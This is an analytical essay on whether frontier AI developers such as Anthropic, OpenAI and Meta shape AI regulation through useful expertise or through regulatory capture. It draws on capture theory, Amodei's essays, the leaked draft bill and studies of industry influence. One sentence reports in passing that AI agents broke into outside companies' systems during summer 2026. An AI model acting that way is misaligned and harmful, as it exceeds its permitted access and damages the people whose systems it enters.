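# Frontier AI Developers' Influence on Regulation: Expertise or Capture

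## How regulatory capture is defined and how AI developers take part in rule-making

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Five come up repeatedly in disputes over AI law: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which makes Muse and the earlier Llama models; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Their interests overlap but are not identical. Meta, for example, has published the weights of many of its models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. A rule that makes developers responsible for other people's alterations therefore burdens Meta more than a company that keeps its weights private.

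Legislators in California, New York, Washington and Brussels have all drafted rules for frontier AI developers, and the developers have taken part in the drafting. Officials have good reason to want their help, because governments lack some of the knowledge they need. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes two gaps. Agencies struggle to hire and keep people who understand current machine-learning systems, and even agencies with experts on staff lack the working knowledge held inside firms, such as how engineers tune a system once customers are using it. Dickinson would rather leave AI to general-purpose law than write new statutes for it, but the gaps are real whether or not one agrees. The companies best able to fill them also have the most money at stake in how they are filled. When a developer helps write its own rules, what separates useful expertise from capture?

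### What counts as capture

The modern idea of regulatory capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The state can coerce, which no private firm can lawfully do, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and help fixing prices.

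Control over entry was the most important part of Stigler's argument. He put the cost to Americans of oil import quotas at about $5 billion a year, and argued that refiners had not sought cash instead because they would have had to share it with every newcomer to refining. He also looked at the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

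Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. Later writers introduced it and have not agreed on what it covers. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, a review of the economic research, gives a broad definition and a narrow one, both of which Dickinson quotes. Broadly, capture is the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention; narrowly, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. Neither definition fits AI well. The broad one would count a company winning an argument on its merits as capture, while the narrow one excludes industries with several competing firms and legislatures, where most of the fighting over AI has taken place.

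The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and historian David Moss give a more usable definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as regulation being "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. It can happen in the text of a law or in its enforcement. It does not require bribery, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that the process need not be corrupt. Carpenter and Moss allow that organised interests other than the regulated industry can also capture a rule, and the *Framework* lists several with a motive to capture AI regulation, including schools, health care, lawyers and media companies.

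Capture also comes in degrees. In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter let B be the benefits of a rule, K its costs, and C the value that capture takes away. Capture is weak as long as B − K − C stays above the minimum that makes a rule worth having, and strong once it drops below. If that minimum is zero, a rule with benefits of 10 and costs of 4 is still worth having when capture takes away 3, but leaves the public worse off than no rule when capture takes away 7. Weak capture calls for repairing the rule, and strong capture for repealing or replacing it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, which matters for AI because critics of a proposed law often treat any sign of industry influence as a reason to have no law.

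### Weaker rules, closed markets and control of information

Stigler described entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. His clearest example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

In weakening capture, by contrast, the industry gets rules removed, softened, delayed or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive" capture, and in their closing chapter they judge that it is probably much more common today than efforts to expand regulation. One reason is that health, safety and environmental rules now apply across many industries, so fewer regulators deal with a single industry. Another is that firms can agree on lower costs more easily than on a barrier that will hurt some of them. Their judgement is about American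 regulation in general and was made before governments wrote any rules for frontier AI. A young industry with a few leading firms could turn out differently.

Information capture is a route to influence that can lead to a weaker rule or a closed market. The law professor Wendy Wagner describes it in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), drawing mostly on pollution rules. US agencies usually make rules by publishing a proposal, inviting comments from anyone, and considering them before issuing the final version. Wagner argues that because nothing limits what participants may send, a well-funded company can submit technical memoranda, request meetings, file follow-ups and threaten to sue, and the agency has to deal with all of it. Every extra document makes it more expensive for anyone else to keep up. Public-interest groups drop out, sometimes halfway through,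 leaving the agency with only one side's facts and lawyers. Withholding information has a similar effect, since outsiders must then pay to find it out or go without.

Wagner's account, unlike the Carpenter and Moss definition, does not require intent. Information capture can occur even when officials are determined to resist it and the dominant company is not trying to manipulate anyone. A developer that overwhelmed an agency with technical detail in good faith would therefore have captured it in Wagner's sense but not in Carpenter and Moss's, though its good faith would not make the public any better off.

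In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from businesses contained less evidence than those from other groups, contrary to what one would expect if companies were flooding agencies with technical material. Universities, governments and civil society organisations supplied more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. However, they measured what commenters cited, not what agencies did with it, and Wagner's mechanism also works through phone calls, meetings and lawsuits, which the study did not cover.

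### A three-step test

Carpenter and Moss turn their definition into a standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
2. Show that the policy moved away from that and toward what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry acted on purpose to bring about the move, and that its action was effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

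The first step, defining the public interest, is harder for AI than for most industries. Carpenter and Moss decline to choose between defining it by the repeated decisions of democratic majorities and by the calculations of welfare economics. As a practical substitute, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket asking whether policy has drifted from the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works for an old agency with a settled mandate, but it helps little when the dispute is over what the first statute should contain.

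California's 2018 consumer privacy law illustrates the test. According to Dickinson, a wealthy real estate developer was funding a ballot initiative to give Californians strong privacy rights. Legislators rushed to pass their own law to head it off, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders that softened the requirements. The law also imposed compliance costs that large platforms could absorb more easily than small advertising firms could. It may therefore have been both weaker than the initiative and harder on newcomers.

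Capture is a plausible reading of the episode, but the evidence falls short of the standard. The second step is well supported, because the initiative gives a written baseline to compare with the law. The first is weaker, because Dickinson measures the law against what voters wanted and adds that this might not have made good policy. The third is the weakest. Legislators had their own reason to act, since they could not have amended the initiative once voters had passed it, and Dickinson does not accuse anyone of bad faith.

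A match between a rule and a company's wishes is weak evidence of capture, though it is the evidence people most often offer. Almost any rule benefits someone, so a search for winners will nearly always find one. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2013) list other explanations for the match: officials may be representing a constituency or giving rational weight to some feature of the firms, or the public and the industry may want the same thing.

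A 1927 decision by the Federal Radio Commission was long a textbook case of capture. The commission refused to widen the broadcast band, which kept competitors off the air and suited existing stations. Moss and a co-author reexamined the record and found no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure. Every major interest group, from listeners to radio manufacturers, had backed the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

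Evidence of motive does not establish whether capture occurred either. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the federal railroad commission, because the commission could be made useful to the railroads. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss observe that it records only the prediction of one man with a stake in the outcome, not what the commission later did. The same caution applies to an AI developer's internal memo or an executive's unguarded remark.

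In the same book, the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that regulators of a complex field have to get specialised information from the firms, and that the firms can use this to their advantage. The resulting rule may visibly favour industry and still serve the public better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Who drafted a clause therefore matters less than how it affects the rule. A clause that a developer's lawyers wrote is expertise if it makes the rule do its job better, however convenient it is for the company.

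Most cases could be settled by comparing the actual rule with the one that would have existed without the developer's involvement, but nobody can observe the second rule. Successive drafts of a bill are the closest substitute. If a provision disappears the week after a company objects to it, the objection is an obvious explanation, but the sponsor may also have been listening to universities, the governor's office or a wavering committee chair. Comparing drafts can also miss influence, because a legislator who expects a fight may leave a provision out before anyone objects. Carpenter and Moss note that the threat of political or legal retaliation can similarly deter a well-meaning regulator. They concede that their standard will miss some real capture, and accept this because they think false alarms are far more common.

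### The channels

Developers reach the people who write rules in eight main ways:

- Letters and proposed amendments: a company tells a bill's sponsor or a governor what it thinks of the bill, often with replacement wording attached.
- Draft bills: a company or its trade association writes a whole text and looks for a legislator to introduce it.
- Lobbyists: paid representatives meet legislators, officials and their staff, mostly in private.
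- Election money: companies, executives and investors give to candidates or to super PACs, US campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate.
- Public comments: companies answer an agency's published request, as OpenAI did in March 2025 when, by Dickinson's account, it urged the US government to ban models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.
- Advisory posts: executives and researchers sit on government boards, task forces and drafting groups.
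- Staff moves: people leave a company for an agency or a legislator's office, or go the other way, which critics call the revolving door.
- Voluntary pledges: companies promise tests or disclosures before any law demands them, and legislators may then copy the promise into law or decide that they need no law.

Some influence comes earlier and affects which problems officials worry about at all. In interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), 15 of 17 AI policy experts named this agenda-setting as a channel of influence. Officials who spend years among an industry's people can also come to share its outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss require the same three steps to show cultural capture as any other kind, and the third is very hard to complete when the alleged cause is a climate of opinion.

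The channels also differ in how much evidence they leave. Anyone can compare a published letter with the final text of a law, but a private meeting may leave only an entry in a lobbying report. Researchers who study influence therefore tend to learn most about the channels that companies expected the public to watch.

### Compute thresholds and preemption

Arguments over laws for frontier models often turn on two technical provisions.

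A compute threshold limits a law to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks and be built into many products, poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, started with a threshold ten times higher and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. Legislators like compute thresholds because a company can estimate a model's compute before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, so a fixed threshold gradually stops reflecting what models can do. Either sort of capture is also easy to look for in the threshold, because a high one can exempt a developer's own models and a low one can catch smaller rivals that lack the staff to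 comply.

Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which overrides any state law that goes further. Carpenter and Moss describe how American officials used ceilings to deregulate. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies blocked the application of state mortgage laws to the banks they supervised. A developer can want a ceiling for an honest reason, since one national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty different ones, or because the national rule is weak or does not exist yet. One can tell the difference by comparing the federal duties with the state duties they would replace.

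## The case that careful developers make regulation better

The fullest defence of developers' involvement in rule-making comes from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully companies build it and how well societies govern it. Many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so a careful company does the most good by changing how the others build it. Amodei helped to found Anthropic on the theory that its existence could reduce the total risk from AI.

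Anthropic's earlier statement of purpose, *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), argued that safety research needs the most capable models because some safety problems appear only in them. The 2026 essays rely more on Anthropic's influence over other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that the November one continues, describes a "middle way" between leaving the technology to others and building it recklessly. Anthropic would show "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially", and other companies would then have to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a race to the top. In the November essay's example, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

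Amodei's November essay warns against trusting big tech to regulate itself, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. In June 2026, Amodei had already called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and a government power to block their release in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he also worried that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". The strongest version of this view is that a careful developer should use its position to obtain binding rules, including rules on itself. This view combines four claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

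### Developers know things that regulators do not

Anthropic describes itself as having "a front-row seat" to a technology that is improving faster than most people realise. In the June essay, Amodei draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be burdensome and still fail. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

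Amodei's best example comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for testing and securing its models. Amodei says that when the company commits to a fixed list of requirements for future models, requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. Only a company that has tried to follow such a list could report this. But the 95% figure is an illustration, not a measurement, and the example supports looser rules, which a developer might want anyway.

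Corrections that raise the developer's own costs would be better evidence. Suppose a company told a legislature that a proposed test missed a danger, outsiders confirmed the problem, and the amended rule was more expensive for the company to follow. The company's knowledge would clearly have improved the rule.

Even then, a government might get the same knowledge without giving the company a say in the drafting. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, observes that uncertainty about what AI is doing stalls good policy ideas, and credits Anthropic with publishing unusually good economic and safety data, which anyone can use. Benton (2026), who left Anthropic to join the independent evaluator METR, agrees in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that people outside the companies can't see what is happening at the frontier, and wants stricter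 incident reporting and independent assessments to fix that. Amodei also proposes "embedded evaluators", outside staff with the same sort of access to a company as its employees. If such arrangements work well, legislatures will depend less on what developers choose to tell them.

### A leading firm gets a hearing that advocates do not

The journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that part of Anthropic's strategy has long been to earn "a seat at the table in Washington" by leading on AI, and to use it to argue for policies adequate to catastrophic risks. Leicht likewise thinks the company's "ability to stay in the room" depends on keeping its models at the frontier.

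Anthropic has access to federal policymakers. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says they wanted to see what the company's June proposals would look like as a bill (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Few advocacy groups could expect such a request, though some people outside frontier companies get a comparable hearing. Yoshua Bengio, who runs a non-profit laboratory, spoke to the UN Security Council about the dangers of AI in September 2026, as did Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) describes the executives' speeches as "very similar to mine". But Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind current AI, so his invitation is a poor guide to how officials treat ordinary campaign groups.

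Getting a hearing also doesn't mean winning agreement. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. One could confirm that a leading firm's position matters by finding offices that rejected a proposal from advocates and later accepted it from a developer, with no scandal or election in between to explain the change. That comparison is difficult in 2026 because AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during the summer and Democrats won both houses of the next Congress in November.

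### One firm's support breaks the industry's united opposition

Companies facing a new rule often warn that it will wreck their industry. If a frontier developer says it can live with the rule, legislators have a reason to doubt the warning.

Amodei made a stronger version of this claim in a post on X on 7 December 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) published in translation as *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He says he concluded from California's SB 1047 that the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. This would make a single company's position close to decisive.

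Decisions by legislators and governors could show whether a developer's support helps a bill become law. A governor or legislator might name that support as the reason for signing or switching sides, or similar bills might fare differently in states where a developer backed them and states where none did. Support that arrives after the sponsor has a majority has not changed the outcome. Any estimate of the benefit would also have to account for what the sponsor gave up to win the support.

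The same post contains evidence that one company's support may not be enough to pass a law. Amodei says the sponsor of California's 2025 transparency law had to keep compromising until a large AI company other than Anthropic was at least neutral. Legislators may discount support from a company they expect to favour regulation, much as they discount objections from one that always opposes it.

### A developer can show that a rule is workable

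When one company already follows a practice, others can't easily call it impossible. Responding to a draft report from California governor Gavin Newsom's AI working group, Anthropic said it already followed many of the recommendations, such as publishing safety and security test results with each major model release. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to a more demanding practice, working with embedded evaluators. He cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent and called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier developers. Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators by November.

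The demonstration would be more convincing if Anthropic published what the practice cost, if outsiders confirmed that the evaluators had the access they needed, and if the company kept the practice even when it delayed a profitable release. If rival companies adopted the practice or a legislature required it, that would show that the example had spread.

A voluntary trial tests only the version of a rule that the company has chosen, and the company can revise that version when it becomes inconvenient. The trial therefore shows that at least this much is workable, but legislators may read it as the most that anyone can reasonably ask. A practice that is easy for a company with thousands of employees may also be hard for a small one. Anthropic (2026) says it is more confident about some parts of its Advanced AI Framework, the legislative proposal it released in June, than about others.

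### Private compromise

In the X post, Amodei ties these claims into a political strategy, saying that Anthropic has consistently sought the strongest law that could pass. Amodei thinks advocates who judge a bill's chances from social media often get them badly wrong, while Anthropic talks to the other developers, learns what they object to and looks for wording that some of them can tolerate. Most of this happens in private, and for every opinion article under Amodei's name, a good deal of unseen work takes as much time.

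A weak law can be a good first step in this strategy. According to the June essay, Anthropic expected serious risks in 2023 and 2024 but did not know what form they would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Legislators could use the resulting evidence to write stricter, better-aimed rules. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for mandatory testing. In November the proposals expanded to include limits on how fast companies may use AI to build better AI.

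Amodei also argues in the post that outsiders can misjudge which rule is stronger. Amodei expects an agency that must justify each decision, for example in court, to be stricter in practice than one free to block any model, even though it sounds weaker. The argument is that having to give reasons makes the first agency more rigorous, while nothing forces the second to work carefully, so it may approve more models. This is plausible, but the post gives no example, and a duty to go to court can also stop an agency from acting at all. Amodei concedes that Anthropic is not free of bias and asks advocates not to dismiss such arguments reflexively.

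The post also addresses the charge of capture. Amodei read some public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as self-interested, and came to think that regulatory capture is real in some industries but that critics apply the idea to AI in a way that makes almost no sense.

### When half a law is better

A compromise bill can be a better choice than a stronger bill that is less likely to pass. Suppose a strong bill would prevent 100 units of harm compared with having no law, and has a 5% chance of passing. It would prevent 0.05 × 100 = 5 units on average. A compromise bill that would prevent 50 units and has a 40% chance of passing would prevent 0.40 × 50 = 20 units on average. The strong bill would need a 20% chance of passing to match it.

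This assumes that the legislature gets only one attempt. Suppose instead that it returns to the subject a few years later, when a bill of strength 100 has a 50% chance of passing. If campaigners hold out for the strong bill now, they have a 5% chance of getting it at once and, if that fails, a 50% chance later. The expected strength of the final law is 5 + 47.5 = 52.5.

The value of asking for the compromise depends on how passing it would affect the later attempt. If it would block any stronger law, they get 50 in 40% of cases and an even chance of 100 in the other 60%, for an expected total of 20 + 30 = 50, slightly less than they would get by holding out. If it would leave the later attempt unaffected, the expected total is 60. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of success later.

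| Chance that the strong bill passes later | Hold out for 100 now | Ask for 50 now, and it blocks a stronger law | Ask for 50 now, and it blocks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33.5 | 38 | 44 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 50 | 60 |
| 70% | 71.5 | 62 | 76 |

With these numbers, compromise is always the better choice if it doesn't block any stronger law. If it blocks every stronger law, refusing is better once the chance of passing one later rises above about 43%. People who expect public alarm about AI to grow therefore have more reason to refuse a weak law that would be hard to replace. The table leaves out the harm a weak law prevents in the meantime, which counts in favour of compromise.

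Defeat can also hurt later attempts at regulation. Amodei believes that advocates pushed too strong a bill in 2024 and made it a partisan cause, which unintentionally helped build the coalition that fought AI regulation over the next two years. If losing with the strong bill cut the later chance from 50% to 40%, holding out would be worth only 43, less than even the blocking compromise.

Whether a weak law blocks stronger ones depends partly on its text. A federal ceiling blocks them most completely when no agency may raise its standards, because only another act of Congress can then tighten the rules. Such a ceiling can also leave the public worse off as soon as it passes, if it replaces stronger state laws. Hashim argued that a draft federal bill from Anthropic, leaked in October 2026, could forestall stronger regulation just when such regulation had become possible. Amodei has since called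 the draft's preemption language too broad and says that federal law should serve mainly as a floor. By contrast, Amodei credits California's modest 2025 law with opening the way to stronger bills in other states.

### Who estimates what can pass

The calculation depends on the 5% and 40% figures, which the company often supplies in private negotiations. If the strong bill's real chance were 25%, its expected value in the single-attempt case would be 25, and the compromise would be a mistake.

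A company has a commercial reason to underestimate how strict a law could pass. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while talking of a $30 trillion market. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to giving him so much power over the pace. Sincerity offers little protection, because people can talk themselves into what suits them. Bengio says he did this for years, "believing what I needed to believe" so he could continue work that might do harm. An executive who would find a strict law painful could sincerely conclude that it has no chance of passing.

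The draft bill gave critics an example. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes the company defending it. Cimino replied that the text did not include everything Anthropic would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, answered that people understand a circulated bill as a request, so a company that opens with a compromise has conceded before anyone asked it to. Hashim thought the company had put its business interests first. Amodei blames haste and admits to not having read the draft, on the grounds that it was never a serious attempt to pass a bill. The text is consistent with either business interests or haste, and people outside the company cannot easily tell which explains it.

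The estimates are also hard to check afterwards. Nobody learns whether a stronger version would have passed once a compromise has. If a strong bill fails, the company can say it predicted this, though its own request for amendments may have contributed to the failure. If one large developer's support matters as much as Amodei says, a developer's prediction that a bill will fail partly reflects its own plan not to support it.

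A company could make its judgement easier to trust by recording its forecasts before each vote and later publishing them alongside those of legislative staff with no stake in the result. If the company repeatedly underestimated strong bills' chances of passing, the comparison would reveal its bias. Advocates should publish their forecasts too, since they have their own reasons to overestimate those chances.

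### The price of the seat

A developer has to stay near the front of the race to keep its influence, but doing so speeds up the race. Amodei accepts this, writing in the November essay that a race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". His defence is that Anthropic has managed this tension, though imperfectly, for six years and has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

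Critics think the downsides have grown over time. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of capabilities. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing that frontier. Benton thinks competition makes every frontier company, not just Anthropic, invest too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

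To extend the invented numbers, suppose the compromise bill would pass 20% of the time without a friendly frontier developer and 40% of the time with one. The developer's presence then adds 10 points of expected strength. If its part in the race adds more than 10 points of harm, the public would be better off without both the company and its influence, unless its safety research or its example to rivals makes up the difference. Nobody has measured the benefit or the harm. The timing is unfavourable, though, because the company speeds up the field every year, while the benefit arrives only if a law passes.

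In an open letter of October 2026, addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", Bengio writes that he does not expect sufficient regulation soon enough, "even while the companies ask for it". He advises those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, arguing that safety work there is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that each company must win because only it can be trusted with the result. In a speech to the Security Council two weeks earlier, he had criticised companies that admit their products could be catastrophic and then say that they are locked in a race.

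The letter concedes that insiders have far more information and resources to do good with than the public has. It is also partly a recruitment appeal, since Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build safer AI and says it needs people. Neither point refutes the advice, but the seat-at-the-table argument raises a problem for it. If the most cautious employees leave, the company will still advise legislators, and its advice may get worse. Benton describes safety researchers who feel caught in this way because they expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop.

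The answer depends on how much those researchers can change from inside their companies. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 and described colleagues' mood as "almost resignation", with people concentrating on making their own work as safe as they could. Such researchers have little say over how fast their company moves or what it tells Congress. They may do more for regulation by taking what they know to an independent evaluator, as Benton did.

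## The case that developers weaken the rules that bind them

Amodei's argument assumes that a careful developer will use its influence to obtain rules that bind itself. Many researchers and campaigners expect developers to weaken those rules instead. A binding rule can delay a product, add costs and expose a company to penalties, so most companies would prefer a mild rule or none. Even if a bill passes, developers can weaken it by persuading its sponsor to exempt some models, move duties from the developer to its customers, or accept a promise in place of a requirement.

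Developers can use their access to officials, their technical authority and their ability to frame the debate to weaken the rules that bind them. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* gives an example from 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which AI Now takes as a sign that the government had agreed to let industry expertise lead. Yet large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, a bill requiring documentation and review of only the most advanced models.

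### What policy experts feared

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues carried out what appears to be the first systematic study of capture in AI policy. They held 17 interviews with people in academia, government and civil society, most of them in the United States. Interviewees described what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then picked the most relevant channels of influence from a table of possible ones.

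Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation in place of law, and rules that place duties on businesses using a model but not on its developer. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

A law can also fail because nobody enforces it. One interviewee recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race, and said that regulators had sometimes let technology companies break old rules for ten years because the regulators didn't understand what was happening. The interviewee worried that years without enforcement make the lack of protection seem normal.

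The table shows how many interviews named each channel as important, with an example of each from the study.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost the US an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying by trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories and supplying computing power they lack |
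| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier OpenAI models |
| Social and intellectual status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles and co-hosting media events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's pledge to fund candidates who share its views |
| Information overload | 1 | Many industry comments on a federal AI risk framework |
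| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Stalling the work of standards bodies |

Nine interviewees described companies controlling what officials could find out, usually by withholding information. Only one raised companies overwhelming an agency with material, which Wagner's theory of information capture emphasises. This fits the finding by Tran and colleagues that business comments on AI proposals contained relatively little evidence.

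Interviewees also explained how a company can support regulation in public while its trade association opposes it. These associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI, and their largest members may have the most say over their positions. Officials can mistake an association's position for the view of the whole industry. One interviewee called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence". Amodei's claim that one supportive developer can break the industry's united opposition is less convincing if that developer also funds an association that opposes the bill.

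Some of the examples could be either expertise or capture. A former congressional staffer described a hearing at which former senior officials, now working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited the company. Companies also sometimes pay for technical staff in government. One interviewee thought that more technical expertise made congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Whether that would be good depends on how well designed the stricter proposals were, which the study did not examine.

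Developers' access to policymakers is easier to document than its effects. Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The extra seat does not show that Microsoft changed anyone's mind about a rule.

Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about industry influence is private and hard to measure. But they did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the people accused of seeking weak rules had no chance to explain themselves. Showing interviewees a list of channels of influence may also have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many worried about how much influence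 the industry had.

### What companies did, according to news reports

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure through the market, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. They then read 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances of these patterns.

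The team drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and used them to check the list. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around four events: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. To find these, the team searched Google News, which returned 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles, because an earlier analysis had rated Reuters the most reliable source, then filtered the headlines and sampled from the 181 relevant articles that remained. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* wrongly describes all 100 articles as coming from around the four events.

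Two researchers coded each article separately, recording the patterns they saw and the passages that supported them. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, shared at least one pattern for another 44, and had none in common for the other 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any pattern they could not agree on. For example, one coder had marked a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of a government, but the team removed the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. Because the coders agreed so little at first, a different team could easily have reached a different total.

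The most common patterns involved influence over public debate and evasion of the law. About 17% of articles described companies disregarding laws and 14% described them relying on contentious interpretations, mainly in antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Almost half of the articles contained an argument that the coders thought served to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15).

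The argument that regulation holds back innovation is older than AI law. *Innovation or irrelevance*, from SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinational companies, describes technology companies using it against the EU's digital platform laws, while trade associations, consultancies and think tanks repeated that innovation meant growth and regulation meant stagnation. Such repetition can make one industry's view sound like common knowledge, whether or not the view is true.

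The numbers depend heavily on who picked the articles. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 articles from the researchers' forum and 2 of the 75 from Reuters. Researchers who worry about corporate influence may be more likely to share stories about lobbying, while a news agency covering a summit may see little of what happens in private. The figures measure how often these patterns appeared in the chosen articles and are weak evidence of how often companies lobby.

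The definitions are also broad. One pattern, a government "adopting industry framing", could include officials persuaded by a good argument. The coders also treated the claim that lawmakers don't understand the technology as a justification for capture. That claim can be convenient for the company making it, but governments do lack some of the knowledge they need.

Evading the law fits the definition of capture less well, because a company that ignores copyright law is breaking a rule rather than shaping one. The evasion becomes weakening capture if regulators leave the rule unenforced because of industry pressure. Birhane and colleagues argue that repeated violations and weakened agencies can together make it normal for AI companies to operate beyond the reach of regulators. That concern is reasonable, but proving it would require evidence of why the regulators failed to act.

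### The comparison with tobacco, drug and oil companies

Birhane and colleagues argue that AI companies are using methods that other industries have used before. Tobacco companies manipulated information and promoted alternative policies to prevent regulation. Drug companies hired former officials and funded think tanks and patient groups. Oil companies paid for university research and sat on academic boards.

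*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) notes that tobacco and asbestos companies concealed and obscured research on their products' harms for decades. Governments that wait for evidence before regulating may have to wait for as long as the industry controls that evidence. Technology companies can cause a similar delay without funding misleading studies, by restricting access to the data that outside researchers need.

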